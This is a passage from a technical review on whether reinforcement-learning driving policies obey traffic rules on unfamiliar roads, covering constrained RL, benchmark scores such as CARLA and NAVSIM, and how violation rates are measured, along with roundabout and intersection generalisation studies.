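where L_r falls as the reward rises and L_c falls as violations become rarer. If the policy commits too many violations, λ goes up and they count for more. So λ does the same job as w, but nobody has to guess it in advance.

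They also replace the expected value of C with a more cautious measure, the average over the worst outcomes. Setting α = 0.5 averages over the worst half, and α = 0.9 over the worst nine-tenths. Because they approximate C by a bell curve, the first average is the mean plus 0.8 standard deviations and the second is the mean plus 0.2.

Their rules require the safe distance described above, ban unnecessary abrupt braking, and set speed limits. They set the limit on C to 7.5. Ignoring the discount, that permits about 0.3 seconds of rule-breaking if each step lasts 0.04 seconds, as in their data. They note that training did not converge with a limit of zero, which would forbid all violations.

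The data came from highD, a set of drone recordings with 16.5 hours of traffic on German highways. Wang and colleagues cut it into 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds, and used 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. In each scenario, they removed one recorded vehicle and had the policy drive to the same destination in its place. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react. These are the compliance rates on the test scenarios:

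| Driver | Safe distance | No needless hard braking | Speed limits | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained RL, α = 0.5 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| Constrained RL, α = 0.9 | 95% | 95% | 97% | 89% |
| RL without the constraint | 14% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Recorded human drivers | 90% | 99% | 65% | 42% |

The policy trained without the constraint had the same reward for reaching its destination and the same penalties for crashing and leaving the road. Its scores show that it learned little about the traffic rules from this reward and these penalties. The human drivers did badly mainly on the speed limits, so a policy trained to imitate them would probably have learned to speed.

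A policy can have a high compliance rate and still drive badly. WCSAC, an earlier constrained method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, also obeyed all three rules 91 per cent of the time. But with α = 0.5 it drove off the road in 45.9 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 2.4 per cent for their own method. Its training episodes also ended earlier, which left less time to break rules.

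The 91 per cent is limited evidence of generalisation. The test scenarios contain new traffic, but they come from the same recordings and the same kind of road. Two thousand scenarios of 40 seconds add up to 22 hours, which is longer than the recordings, so some scenarios must overlap in time. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they kept overlapping scenarios on the same side of the training-test split. They also do not give compliance rates for the training scenarios, so readers cannot calculate the generalisation gap.

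### A critic that scores planned trajectories

Many RL algorithms, PPO among them, train two networks: an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which predicts the return from a given situation. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, keep the critic but replace the actor with a motion planner, a conventional program that works out trajectories for the car. The reward for training the critic is the robustness of the traffic rules, and the critic's output then serves as the planner's cost function. In simplified form, the critic learns

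V(s) = E[ρ₁ + γρ₂ + γ²ρ₃ + …]

for a car in situation s, and the planner picks the trajectory that leads to the highest V.

The critic helps the planner avoid violations that would occur beyond its planning horizon. Suppose a planner with a three-second horizon evaluates staying at 130 km/h in a lane with a slow lorry in the distance. The car would break no rule in those three seconds, but a critic trained on many such approaches that ended with too small a gap will give the trajectory a low score, so the planner can slow down or change lanes early. The planner also makes the car's behaviour easier to inspect than a neural network would, since every option is an explicit trajectory.

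Huang and colleagues also used highD, and wrote three German interstate rules in STL with references to the law behind each. They present their results as heatmaps and give no violation rates, so their method can't be ranked against Wang and colleagues' 91 per cent. Neither study can show whether a policy yields, because highD has no roundabouts or crossing traffic. A learned critic also has to generalise. If it has never seen a junction, its scores there may be wrong, and the planner will follow them.

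### How many rules researchers encode

A reward function with only three traffic rules is not unusual. For 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues list five works that reward staying in the lane, four that penalise speeding, and one that penalises following too closely. They cite only one work that covers right of way or keeping to the correct lane in a turn, and it covers both. They found no mechanism for complying with several traffic laws at once or for relaxing one when necessary. Most of the reward functions added their terms together, and researchers often tuned any weights by hand. Rulebooks, which rank the rules by priority, are one proposed alternative.

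Later work has widened the range somewhat. The reward in *MTA-RL* (2026), a system for urban driving, covers traffic lights, stop signs and yielding to pedestrians. It handles all three as slowing down in time, using one graded term that depends on the distance to whichever constraint is active. This is simple, but it works only if something else has already determined whether the car has to stop. The 2026 highway experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues has only three goals, which are to avoid collisions, go fast and prefer the right lane. Manas and colleagues concluded in 2025 that most research still covers a subset of the rules, such as highway driving or basic signals, and they call encoding even one country's full traffic code daunting.

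A lack of formal rules is only part of the reason. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) formalises German rules for intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. An RL reward could in principle use these rules, which include duties to yield that a highway study never needs.

### Rules about places and rules about road users

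How a predicate is defined affects which roads it works on. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues define "in the right lane" as having a sideways coordinate above 0.6. This works on their simulated highway, but the same number could describe the wrong lane on a road with different lanes or in a country that drives on the left. Talamini and colleagues instead number the lanes from the right and check whether the next one over is clear. This works on a road of any width, as long as traffic keeps right.

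Yielding depends even more on how the predicate is written. Imagine a reward for one particular roundabout that penalises a car for passing the point x = 40 while another vehicle is in a marked zone to its right. There, it would punish exactly the right behaviour. At a roundabout whose entry is at x = 55, it would penalise a car that is still on its way to the line. The legal duty contains no such numbers. It concerns a relation between two road users, one entering and one already approaching, and a predicate can express it in those terms:

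b = 1 if the car enters while a vehicle with priority is approaching, and that vehicle has to brake or swerve to avoid it

This test works at any roundabout, whatever its size or number of exits, provided the simulator knows who has priority.

A predicate for one type of junction can also omit the duty to give way. Talamini and colleagues' intersection rule limits speed but does not cover priority, and their simulator has no right-of-way rules. A car that enters at speed 10 and hits a crossing vehicle has fully complied with the rule. Their policy could learn to let others go first only from the consequences of crashing.

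The policy must also be able to observe the relation that the predicate tests. If it learns right of way among law-abiding vehicles without observing which road has priority, it can only be used where the priorities are the same as in training. Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023) represent the scene as a graph, a network of nodes and links that can describe any road layout. They process it with a graph neural network, which can handle any number of surrounding vehicles and whose output doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed. This makes it easier for a policy to apply what it learned about one pair of cars to another pair elsewhere.

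Even if a predicate expresses the law perfectly, it scores only the driving that happens in training. A policy trained only at roundabouts with curved kerbs could therefore still learn to slow down for curved kerbs rather than roundabouts.

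## How is compliance measured across different scenarios?

Testing a policy on roads outside its training scenarios is the only way to tell whether it learned to yield or just to slow down for kerbs. Testers then have to calculate a violation rate, and their choice of denominator can make the same policy look lawful or reckless.

### Violations per episode, per kilometre and per occasion

Suppose a policy breaks a rule V times in a test of E episodes and D kilometres. The rule applied on A occasions, and the policy never broke it more than once on the same occasion. A tester can report V/E, V/D or V/A, and the last of these gives the compliance rate, 1 − V/A. The per-episode figure depends on it as follows:

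V/E = (A/E) × (V/A)

Violations per episode equal the number of chances to break the rule per episode multiplied by the share of those chances on which the policy broke it. A low figure may only mean that the test offered few chances.

In an invented example, two policies each drive 500 one-kilometre routes, one in a suburb with hardly any traffic lights and the other in a city centre.

| | Suburban policy | City policy |
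|---|---|---|
| Red lights met | 20 | 600 |
| Red lights run | 12 | 18 |
| Violations per 100 episodes | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Violations per 100 km | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Compliance rate | 40% | 97% |

The suburban policy has a lower violation rate than the other policy per episode or per kilometre, but it runs most of the red lights it encounters.

This can also distort a generalisation gap. Suppose the suburban policy had trained in the city and run 60 per cent of the lights there, as it did in the suburb. It would have had 72 violations per 100 episodes in training and 2.4 in the suburb, so it would seem 30 times more lawful on unfamiliar roads even though its behaviour had not changed.

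Dividing by the number of occasions on which a rule applied shows how little evidence there sometimes is. With 20 red lights, an observed compliance rate of 40 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 64 per cent. Even a policy that stopped at all 20 might fail to stop at as many as 14 per cent of red lights in the long run.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one occasion. If a car waits at a red light for 60 seconds and then drives through it in 2, it has complied for 97 per cent of the time, but it still ran the light. Each approach to a red light should therefore count as one occasion. A speed limit, however, applies all the time, so the share of the distance driven within the limit is a sensible measure.

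### CARLA's driving score

CARLA has a public leaderboard that ranks driving systems on routes through its simulated towns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, gives each route a driving score of R × P, where R is the percentage of the route that the car completed and P is the infraction penalty:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Each n is the number of infractions of one type, and each c is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light, 0.4 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

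The previous version worked differently. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, which was 0.7 for a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. For a car that completes its route and commits no other infraction, the two versions compare as follows:

| Red lights run | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
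| 2 | 49.0 | 55.6 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

The first violation lowers the score by about the same amount under both formulas, but later ones lower it much less under the new formula, version 2.1. Under the old formula, a car that drove half the route lawfully and then stopped for good scored 50, one point more than a car that finished after running two red lights. Under the new one, the car that finishes scores higher. Anyone comparing driving scores from different years therefore has to check which version produced them. The sample output on the current page gives a penalty of 0.8 for a single red light, which matches neither formula.

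Neither version of the score shows how well a car complied with traffic law. A car can score 71 by finishing its route but running one red light, or by breaking no rules but getting lost after 71 per cent of the route. The leaderboard lists each type of infraction separately, but only per kilometre, so readers can't tell how many red lights the car encountered.

The score also covers few rules. It penalises driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, but not speeding. It also does not penalise a car that enters a roundabout and forces another driver to brake, unless the two collide. Other benchmarks have similarly narrow measures, including MetaDrive's "rule violation" measure.

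### The traffic rules in NAVSIM

NAVSIM scores a plan for the next four seconds. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* gives the formula for the first version of the score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC measures whether a plan avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the time to a possible collision, and C comfort. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that this version gives driving direction zero weight and has no term for traffic lights. A plan that runs a red light on an empty road can therefore get full marks.

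Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM v2, which adds both rules as factors:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort. The new factors have these definitions:

- **Traffic-light compliance (TLC)** is 0 if any corner of the car enters an area marked for a red light while the light is red, and 1 otherwise.
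- **Driving-direction compliance (DDC)** depends on the greatest distance that the car covers in an oncoming lane within any one second, outside intersections. It is 1 for less than 2 metres, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 for more.

Because the factors multiply, running one red light reduces the whole plan's score to zero, which is stricter than CARLA. But a plan gets full credit for traffic-light compliance when there is no red light nearby, which makes the average almost useless for comparing policies. In Cao and colleagues' leaderboard table for March 2026, all eleven systems score between 99.3 and 100 per cent on traffic lights in the first stage of the test. One of them, a baseline that keeps the car's current speed and direction, scores 99.3 on traffic lights and 11.4 overall.

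The first stage has 450 scenes, so 99.3 per cent means that this baseline ran a red light in three of them. According to Löwens and colleagues, 98 scenes have a red light on the route. Even among those 98, the baseline's compliance rate is about 97 per cent, although it ignores lights completely. Many of the cars were presumably already standing, or too far from the line to reach it in four seconds. A scene is therefore a weak test of compliance unless a car that ignored the light would have crossed the line.

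NAVSIM v2 also compares the policy with the recorded human driver. If the human scored 0 on a term, the policy automatically gets 1. Cao and colleagues justify this filter with a scene in which a truck hid a green signal and the dataset recorded it as red, so the human seemed to have run a red light. The filter corrects such errors, but it would also excuse a policy for running a red light that the human actually ran. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide important failures, since human driving isn't always a reliable standard for safety.

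In a second stage, the policy plans again from artificial camera views near the place the human driver reached after four seconds. The final score multiplies the results of the two stages. Across 83 planners, a reduced version of this score predicted closed-loop driving results in nuPlan better than a single-stage score did (R² of 0.8 against 0.7). Cao and colleagues had to leave out the traffic-light term because nuPlan does not support it in closed loop, so the comparison does not show that this term predicts anything.

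EPDMS scores also aren't always comparable, because researchers use the name for results from different tests. *CodeWAM* (2026) and *DriveWLA* (2026) report it on navtest, the larger set of scenes from the first version, and CodeWAM uses only one stage with non-reactive traffic. Cao and colleagues discourage this. The planner DrivoR scores about 90 on navtest and 54.5 on the official two-stage leaderboard. *WA-JEPA* (2026) also distinguishes corrected scores, where the evaluation software recomputes the totals after applying the human filter.

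### Formal monitors

CARLA and NAVSIM each check a short, fixed list of rules. A formal monitor is a program that checks a trajectory against any rule written in temporal logic. Manas and colleagues note that the German formalisations described earlier make such checks possible, including for right of way, which neither benchmark scores directly. A monitor needs only the positions and speeds of the vehicles, the map and the signals, so a tester can use the same one on training and unseen roads.

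A monitor can also credit a car with obeying a rule that never applied. In logic, "if the light is red, the car stops" is true whenever the light is not red. In STL, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). Let A be "a red light is less than 30 metres ahead", with robustness 30 − d at a distance of d metres. A car 200 metres from the light satisfies the rule by a margin of at least 170, however it drives. Averaging robustness over the whole trip would hide a violation among such values. The monitor should therefore record when A holds and score compliance only at those times.

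Someone also has to establish which of a traffic code's hundreds of premises hold in each scene. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, partly automated this for Chinese law. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and had a language model link each provision to a catalogue of 227 scene features, such as a T-junction or a work zone. They also cut 5,897 traffic scenarios into 104,608 segments, which contained only 896 distinct combinations of features. For each combination, their system lists what the car must and must not do.

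Such lists could supply the missing denominator, since every segment that matches a provision is an occasion when the rule applied. They also help in choosing the divisor. A monitor can count the moments when a duty such as yielding arises, but a prohibition such as a ban on overtaking holds over a stretch of road, so it makes more sense to divide by the kilometres on which the ban was in force.

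The matching is not yet reliable enough to use without checking. Jian and colleagues' system found 95 per cent of the features that belonged to a provision, but only 76 per cent of the features it identified were correct. Without their method, the same language model found 96 per cent, but only 19 per cent of those it identified were correct. A monitor with such errors would count some situations where the rule did not apply, and could record violations by cars that did nothing wrong.

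### What a policy can score without observing the traffic

An August 2026 experiment by Löwens and colleagues casts doubt on whether a high score on these benchmarks shows that a policy observed and responded to traffic lights and other vehicles. In the experiment, the planner DrivoR relied on memories of earlier drives instead of live camera images.

DrivoR converts camera images into a compact code, proposes 64 trajectories, scores them and picks the best. Löwens and colleagues stored the codes from earlier drives in the training data, with the car's position and heading. At test time, their modified planner looked up to ten of these memories from within 20 metres, at most one from each earlier drive. The memories could include the position of a stop line or how busy the place usually is, but not the current colour of a light. The planner still received the car's own motion and a navigation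 command. They also tested a version with neither cameras nor memories.

| Planner's input | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Traffic-light compliance on v2 (stage 1 / stage 2) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 99.8% / 98.3% | 61.0 |
| Memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 100.0% / 98.7% | 34.7 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 28.3 | 100.0% / 99.3% | 11.6 |

Removing the cameras did not lower traffic-light compliance on NAVSIM v2. The planner with neither cameras nor memories had the best record of the three, even though it had no way of detecting a traffic light. The differences are tiny (99.8 per cent in stage 1 means one violation in 450 scenes), but a test of traffic-light compliance should distinguish a planner that can see the lights from one that can't.

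Löwens and colleagues give two reasons why it did not. The car's recorded motion often reveals that the human driver had already started to brake, so the planner only has to keep braking. The planners without cameras also drove more cautiously, so they met fewer conflicts in four seconds. In the scenes with a red light on the route, the overall score was 49.9 with memories and 50.3 with cameras.

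The loss was evident on Bench2Drive, whose closed-loop routes start with the car at a standstill, so the initial speed provides no clues. With memories, the planner completed 9.5 per cent of the 220 routes without an infraction, compared with 30.5 per cent with cameras. On the 45 routes built around traffic lights and other controlled junctions, its success rate fell from 26.7 per cent with cameras to 4.4 per cent with memories, and it ran more red lights.

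Without cameras, the planner often stood still on Bench2Drive, so Löwens and colleagues made it pick the trajectory with the most predicted progress, without using its own collision predictions. This setting, which the camera planner did not have, may explain some of the memory planner's extra collisions and red-light violations. It can't explain the drop in driving score, because it raised the memory planner's score from 26.6 to 34.7.

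Results from two more simulators help identify what made the difference. On 14 NAVSIM scenes in RealEngine, the planner with memories did as well as the one with cameras when each made a single plan (87.1 against 86.6), but it fell behind when they had to keep driving for the same short period (72.3 against 88.2). On HUGSIM, some drives lasted almost a minute, but the gap was small (32.2 against 36.4), probably because most of the routes were straight and simple. A long test is therefore not enough to show the difference unless other road users require a response.

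The Pittsburgh result described earlier made it unlikely that the planner had memorised the test locations during training, and the Bench2Drive results did not support that idea either. When Löwens and colleagues removed two simulated towns from the ordinary camera planner's training data, its driving score in those towns was 61.2, compared with 61.0 when the towns were included.

### Separating skill from lawfulness

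A policy that drives off the road in the middle of a junction scores badly, but it has not necessarily misunderstood the law. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of failure with a benchmark of 269 ordinary left and right turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. They tested six released driving models that rely largely on imitation, some of which were also fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

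Four of these models had NAVSIM scores. On 2,406 NAVSIM scenes in which the human driver turned, 86 to 95 per cent of the models' plans succeeded. A plan that ran a red light counted as a failure. In closed loop, the same models passed only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the test was more lenient. A turn failed if the car left the road, caused a collision, stalled, didn't take the turn or never reached the junction, but not if it ran a red light or crossed a lane marking.

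NAVSIM makes turning easy because every plan starts from a state that a human driver reached. In about half of the scenes, the car is already turning. In closed-loop tests, the car has to deal with its own small errors. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees in the worse direction at the entrance to a junction, models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns that they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Only about a tenth of all failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. The benchmark therefore mostly measures steering, and a pass rate of 9 per cent does not measure whether the model obeys traffic lights.

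The ability to turn can carry over to new roads. Gao and colleagues retrained a small part of an open-source lane-keeping model, first on recorded drives and then with DAgger in one of three simulators. Its pass rate rose from 19 to 76 per cent in that simulator, and from 11 to 56 per cent and 3 to 47 per cent in the other two, where it had no such training. This is good evidence that the model learned to turn in general. But the pass rate does not reflect whether the model stops at red lights.

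Lack of skill can also make a policy look more lawful than it is. In one of the simulators, the six models never reached 16 to 40 per cent of the turns, usually because the benchmark had already ended the drive after the car left its route. The count also omits any red lights further along the route, so a policy that often gets lost will have few violations per episode and may never reach the difficult junctions.

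### What a compliance report should contain

The following table, again with invented numbers, shows a way to report compliance that avoids these problems. The last count includes junctions the car never reached.

| Rule | Roads | Occasions | Obeyed | Broken | Skill failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at red | Training towns | 400 | 388 | 8 | 4 |
| Stop at red | New town | 400 | 340 | 20 | 40 |
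| Yield at roundabout | Training layouts | 300 | 285 | 9 | 6 |
| Yield at roundabout | New layouts | 300 | 210 | 60 | 30 |

If skill failures count against the policy, its success rate at red lights drops from 97 to 85 per cent on new roads. If the tester excludes them, the compliance rate drops only from 98 to 94 per cent, so most of the decline at red lights comes from skill failures. At roundabouts, the success rate drops by 25 points and the compliance rate by 19, so most of that decline comes from failing to yield. The report should give both figures, because the car may lose control at the same junctions where it would have broken the rule.

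The list of rules has to be explicit, since violations of unchecked rules go unrecorded. A report that covers only red lights and collisions should say so instead of calling the policy "law-abiding". It should also use a separate row for cases where the car would have complied simply by continuing as it was.

"New roads" is too vague a description of the test. A new town may have the same kinds of junction as the training towns or kinds that were absent from training, and the traffic may change while the roads stay the same. The experiment with memories suggests that a policy can pass a test of one kind of change without being able to handle another, so each kind needs its own row.

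Compliance rates are easier to interpret alongside results for human drivers. In the German motorway recordings described earlier, human drivers kept to the speed limits in only 65 per cent of cases, so a policy that did so in 90 per cent would be unusually lawful by comparison. At red lights, a compliance rate of 90 per cent would be alarming. NAVSIM's filter can let the human result cancel the policy's result, but the two should be reported side by side. The human result should also come from people who drive the same scenarios. Gao and colleagues replayed recorded human drives, which passed 88 to 100 per cent of the turns, but a replayed car can't brake for a car that the simulator has added. They plan to have human drivers take the same turns in closed loop.

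## Do policies obey the rules in layouts they never trained on?

Researchers have often tested RL policies on roads outside the training set, but they have seldom counted how many traffic rules the policies broke. They usually record whether the car arrived and whether it crashed, which is only indirect evidence of whether it obeyed the law. A car that fails to yield is more likely to crash, but other drivers will often avoid the collision.

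### The Parma roundabouts

Capasso and colleagues trained their policy on a single roundabout with three entries and also tested it on a second one with a different shape and number of entries. The figures average three sets of 3,000 attempts, in light, medium and heavy traffic.

| Driver | Roundabout | Got through | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | Training | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
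| Trained policy | Unseen | 91.0% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Always goes in | Unseen | 67.6% | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| Random actions | Unseen | 68.4% | 27.0% | 4.6% |

Crashes were nearly eight times as common on the unseen roundabout. Still, the policy avoided about three-quarters of the crashes that a car ignoring the traffic would have had, so it was not replaying a fixed series of actions. A success rate can mean little on its own, since the car that ignored the traffic and always entered still got through two times out of three.

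The new roundabout was larger and had up to 20 other vehicles, compared with 8 in training. Some of the drop may therefore come from the heavier traffic rather than the road, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The reward did penalise something close to a failure to yield. The car lost up to 0.005 for each step in which it cut in front of a circulating vehicle, within the distance that vehicle would cover in three seconds. The maximum penalty was about the same as the 0.0045 per step that the car earned for driving at its target speed, and the penalty shrank to zero at the most aggressive setting. Capasso and colleagues do not report how often the policy cut in on either roundabout, and an entry that made another driver brake hard would still appear in the table as a success.

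A lawful driver can have a low success rate. On the training roundabout, a hand-written rule that entered only when no other car was within 25 metres had the lowest success rate in the study, although it may well have been the most lawful driver. It never crashed, but it ran out of time in 54 per cent of attempts.

### More roundabouts, and noise

*From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi, 2020) tests whether training on more roundabouts helps by comparing several ways of training. It keeps the reward and the test roundabout but removes the time limit.

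| Training | Got through | Crashed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One roundabout | 90.7% | 9.3% | 103 |
| Five roundabouts | 89.1% | 10.9% | 100 |
| Four roundabouts, with a fifth for validation | 95.2% | 4.8% | 108 |
| Five roundabouts, with noise | 97.9% | 2.1% | 116 |
| Four roundabouts, validation and noise | 99.1% | 0.9% | 137 |

For validation, the researchers repeatedly tested the policy on a fifth roundabout during training and saved the version that did best there. The noise consisted of errors in the positions and sizes of other vehicles, brief failures to detect them, changes to the car's own path, and a new shape for the entry lanes every 1,000 episodes.

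Training on five roundabouts gave slightly worse results on new ones than training on just one, although the policy succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on the five it had trained on. The decline could be chance, because there is only one figure for each way of training. Setting one roundabout aside for validation helped more, even though it left one fewer to train on. This suggests that the policy became too specialised at some point in training and that the researchers were right to pick an earlier version.

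The noise was meant to prepare the policy for real sensors, but it also improved driving on the unseen roundabout. Reshaping the entry lanes makes their shape a less reliable cue, which should discourage habits like slowing for a curved kerb. Changing the car's path also stops it from following the same line every time. Gao and colleagues similarly found that, for a policy trained by imitation, the turning ability that carried over to other simulators came from situations its own driving had produced. But the Parma experiment added all the kinds of noise together, so it can't show which kinds mattered.

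The best policy also took a third more steps than the original. Waiting longer reduces crashes whether or not the policy has learned who goes first, so some of the improvement may come from caution alone.

Capasso and colleagues then tried this policy at a junction where a side road joins a main road, a type of layout it had not trained on. It got through in 97.0 per cent of attempts and crashed in 3.0 per cent, while the policy trained on one roundabout crashed in 8.1 per cent. The result is encouraging, but there were at most six other vehicles, and without a baseline policy that always goes in, it is hard to say how difficult the junction was. The policy also drove a real car onto a roundabout in Parma more than 100 times without error. Its training set had included a synthetic copy of that roundabout, so this tested the policy on real traffic and sensors but not on a new layout.

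### Intersections where priority varies

*End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues, 2021), a third study from Parma, did count right-of-way violations. It trained cars at three intersections, with three, four and eight entry lanes. The same policy drove every car. Signs determined priority, and when two cars had the same sign or no sign, the one coming from the right had priority.

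The researchers kept changing the signs, so the same entry did not always have priority. A policy that had memorised "wait at this entry" would have failed. At the largest intersection, cars averaged 8.2 m/s with no sign, 7.4 m/s with a yield sign and 5.9 m/s with a stop sign, so the policy responded to the signs or to the priorities that came with them.

The observation made the task much easier, however, because it showed other cars in black if they had priority over the policy's car and in white if they did not. Software had already applied the legal rule, so the policy only had to learn how to respond to a black car. The reward subtracted 1 for a crash with a black car and 0.5 for a crash with a white one. There was no penalty for going ahead of a black car if nobody crashed.

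To test right of way, the researchers started all the cars at the same time and speed, so that they reached the intersection almost together. An episode counted as an infraction if any car crossed before one that had priority. This happened in 1.5, 1.0 and 13.7 per cent of episodes at the three intersections.

The largest intersection looks terrible, but it also had the most cars. If each of n cars breaks the rule independently with probability p, the share of episodes with at least one infraction is

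1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight cars, 13.7 per cent of episodes corresponds to about 1.8 per cent per car, compared with about 0.5 and 0.25 per cent at the smaller intersections. The largest intersection is still the worst, but by a smaller margin than in the raw figures.

All three were training intersections. To test the policy on unseen ones, Capasso and colleagues used drone recordings of traffic at four real intersections. The policy completed more than 99 per cent of 2,702 attempts. But the recorded drivers could not react to a car that had not been there, so the researchers gave the policy's car the lowest priority everywhere. Yielding to everybody was therefore always correct, and a policy that had learned nothing about signs could have passed. The researchers also did not count infractions in this test, so the study has no figure for new layouts to compare with its right-of-way count for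 familiar ones.

### From one map to a thousand

Five roundabouts is a small training set. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, could use a much larger one with PGDrive, an earlier simulator from the group that made MetaDrive. Like MetaDrive, PGDrive builds maps from blocks. It has seven block types, including roundabouts, T-junctions and four-way intersections.

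Each policy trained on one of seven sets of maps, ranging in size from one map to 1,000, and all were tested on the same unseen maps. The reward increased with progress along the lane and with speed, and jerky steering reduced it slightly. Reaching the destination added 20, crashing subtracted 10, and "violating the traffic rule" subtracted 5.

The policy trained on a single map showed a large generalisation gap. As the number of training maps grew, the success rate on unseen maps rose, crashes became rarer, and test performance caught up with training performance. This happened with both RL algorithms tested, and Li and colleagues obtained the same result in MetaDrive. The gap closed partly because performance on the training maps fell as there were more of them to learn, but performance on unseen maps also improved.

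Both studies also report a sharp fall in "traffic rule violations", which in both simulators means driving off the road. PGDrive detects this when the wheels touch a solid white line. The fall therefore doesn't show whether the policies generalise traffic law, because a car could ignore everyone's right of way and still have a violation rate of zero if it stayed between the lines.

The policies could hardly have learned more traffic law than this. Their observations included distances to nearby objects, the car's own motion, its position between the road edges, points along the route and, in PGDrive, the four nearest vehicles, but no signs or signals. The speed reward increased up to 120 km/h in PGDrive and 80 km/h in MetaDrive, regardless of any local limit.

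The experiments are good evidence about skill, though, and PGDrive helps explain what kind of variety matters. Li and colleagues trained one policy on 300 maps of one block each and another on 100 maps of three blocks each, so both trained on 300 blocks. Both policies mastered their own training maps, but the one trained on single blocks did worse on new three-block maps. Learning to drive roundabouts and curves separately was evidently not enough to prepare it for a road that had both.

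Training in varied traffic also helped. A policy trained at traffic densities from 0 to 0.4 did better than one trained only at 0.1, even at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither had trained on. In a separate test with obstacles on the road, policies trained on few maps had few collisions in training but many on new maps. Adding a limit on collisions to the training, like the limit on violations described earlier, cut collisions on new maps by about half, but the policies still collided more often there than in training.

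All of these test maps contain the same seven types of block as the training maps. They are new examples of familiar types.

### From generated maps to real ones

The benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues tested the policies trained on generated maps in 100 real scenarios, imported from recordings by the driverless-car company Waymo. Training on more generated maps did not improve the results. A policy can thus close its generalisation gap within a simulator and still do poorly on real roads.

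Training on real scenarios did help. In one experiment that kept the training set at 100 scenarios, policies succeeded more often on unseen real roads as the share of real scenarios rose from none to all. Policies trained on more than 100 real scenarios did slightly better in testing than in training. Li and colleagues think this is because they chose the test scenarios by hand, while the training set still contained faulty recordings.

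*TrafficGen* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference. The paper's neural network, also called TrafficGen, learns from Waymo recordings how to place vehicles on a real road map and move them. Feng and colleagues trained RL policies on four sets of 1,000 scenarios and tested them on 100 real scenarios whose maps were not in any training set. They used the same reward as MetaDrive.

| Training scenarios | Reached destination | Collisions per episode |
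|---|---|---|
| Generated maps, scripted traffic | 31% | 2.82 |
| Real maps, recorded traffic | 60% | 3.65 |
| Real maps, TrafficGen traffic | 62% | 3.01 |
| Real maps, denser TrafficGen traffic | 61% | 2.14 |

The success rate with generated maps was half that with real ones. The generated set differs from the others in both roads and traffic, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the gap. The differences among the other three success rates are too small to be meaningful, given the variation between training runs.

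Feng and colleagues call the last column "safety violation", and by this measure the worst policy does better than the one trained on recorded traffic. Leaving the road ended an episode in this test but a collision did not, so a car that soon drove off the road had less time to hit anything. Even the best of these policies failed to reach its destination in more than a third of episodes, which means that many of them lacked the basic skill needed to obey the law.

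### Trained at junctions, tested at a roundabout

Few experiments seem to withhold a whole type of layout from training. Several of the studies in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) include roundabouts, but as part of a longer urban route or as a harder manoeuvre, which alone doesn't show how a policy would handle a roundabout if it had never trained on one. *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) describes moving a policy from two-lane intersections to a single-lane one, a smaller change than a new type of layout, and reports a high success rate there. The policy received some extra training before it was tested on overtaking, a less similar task.

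In *DQ-GAT*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained an RL policy in CARLA on four situations without traffic lights: a right turn and a left turn at a T-junction, and a left turn and a straight crossing at a four-way intersection. They then tested it at a five-way intersection and a roundabout. The policy chose only the speed, while a conventional controller steered along the route. Each crash carried a penalty of 50, and at all other times the reward rose with speed. A run counted as a success if the car arrived without a collision.

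| Driver | Roundabout, regular traffic | Roundabout, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| RL policy | 87.3% | 77.7% |
| Hand-written rule that waits for a gap | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| Imitation of cautious human driving | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Imitation of aggressive human driving | 26.7% | 2.0% |

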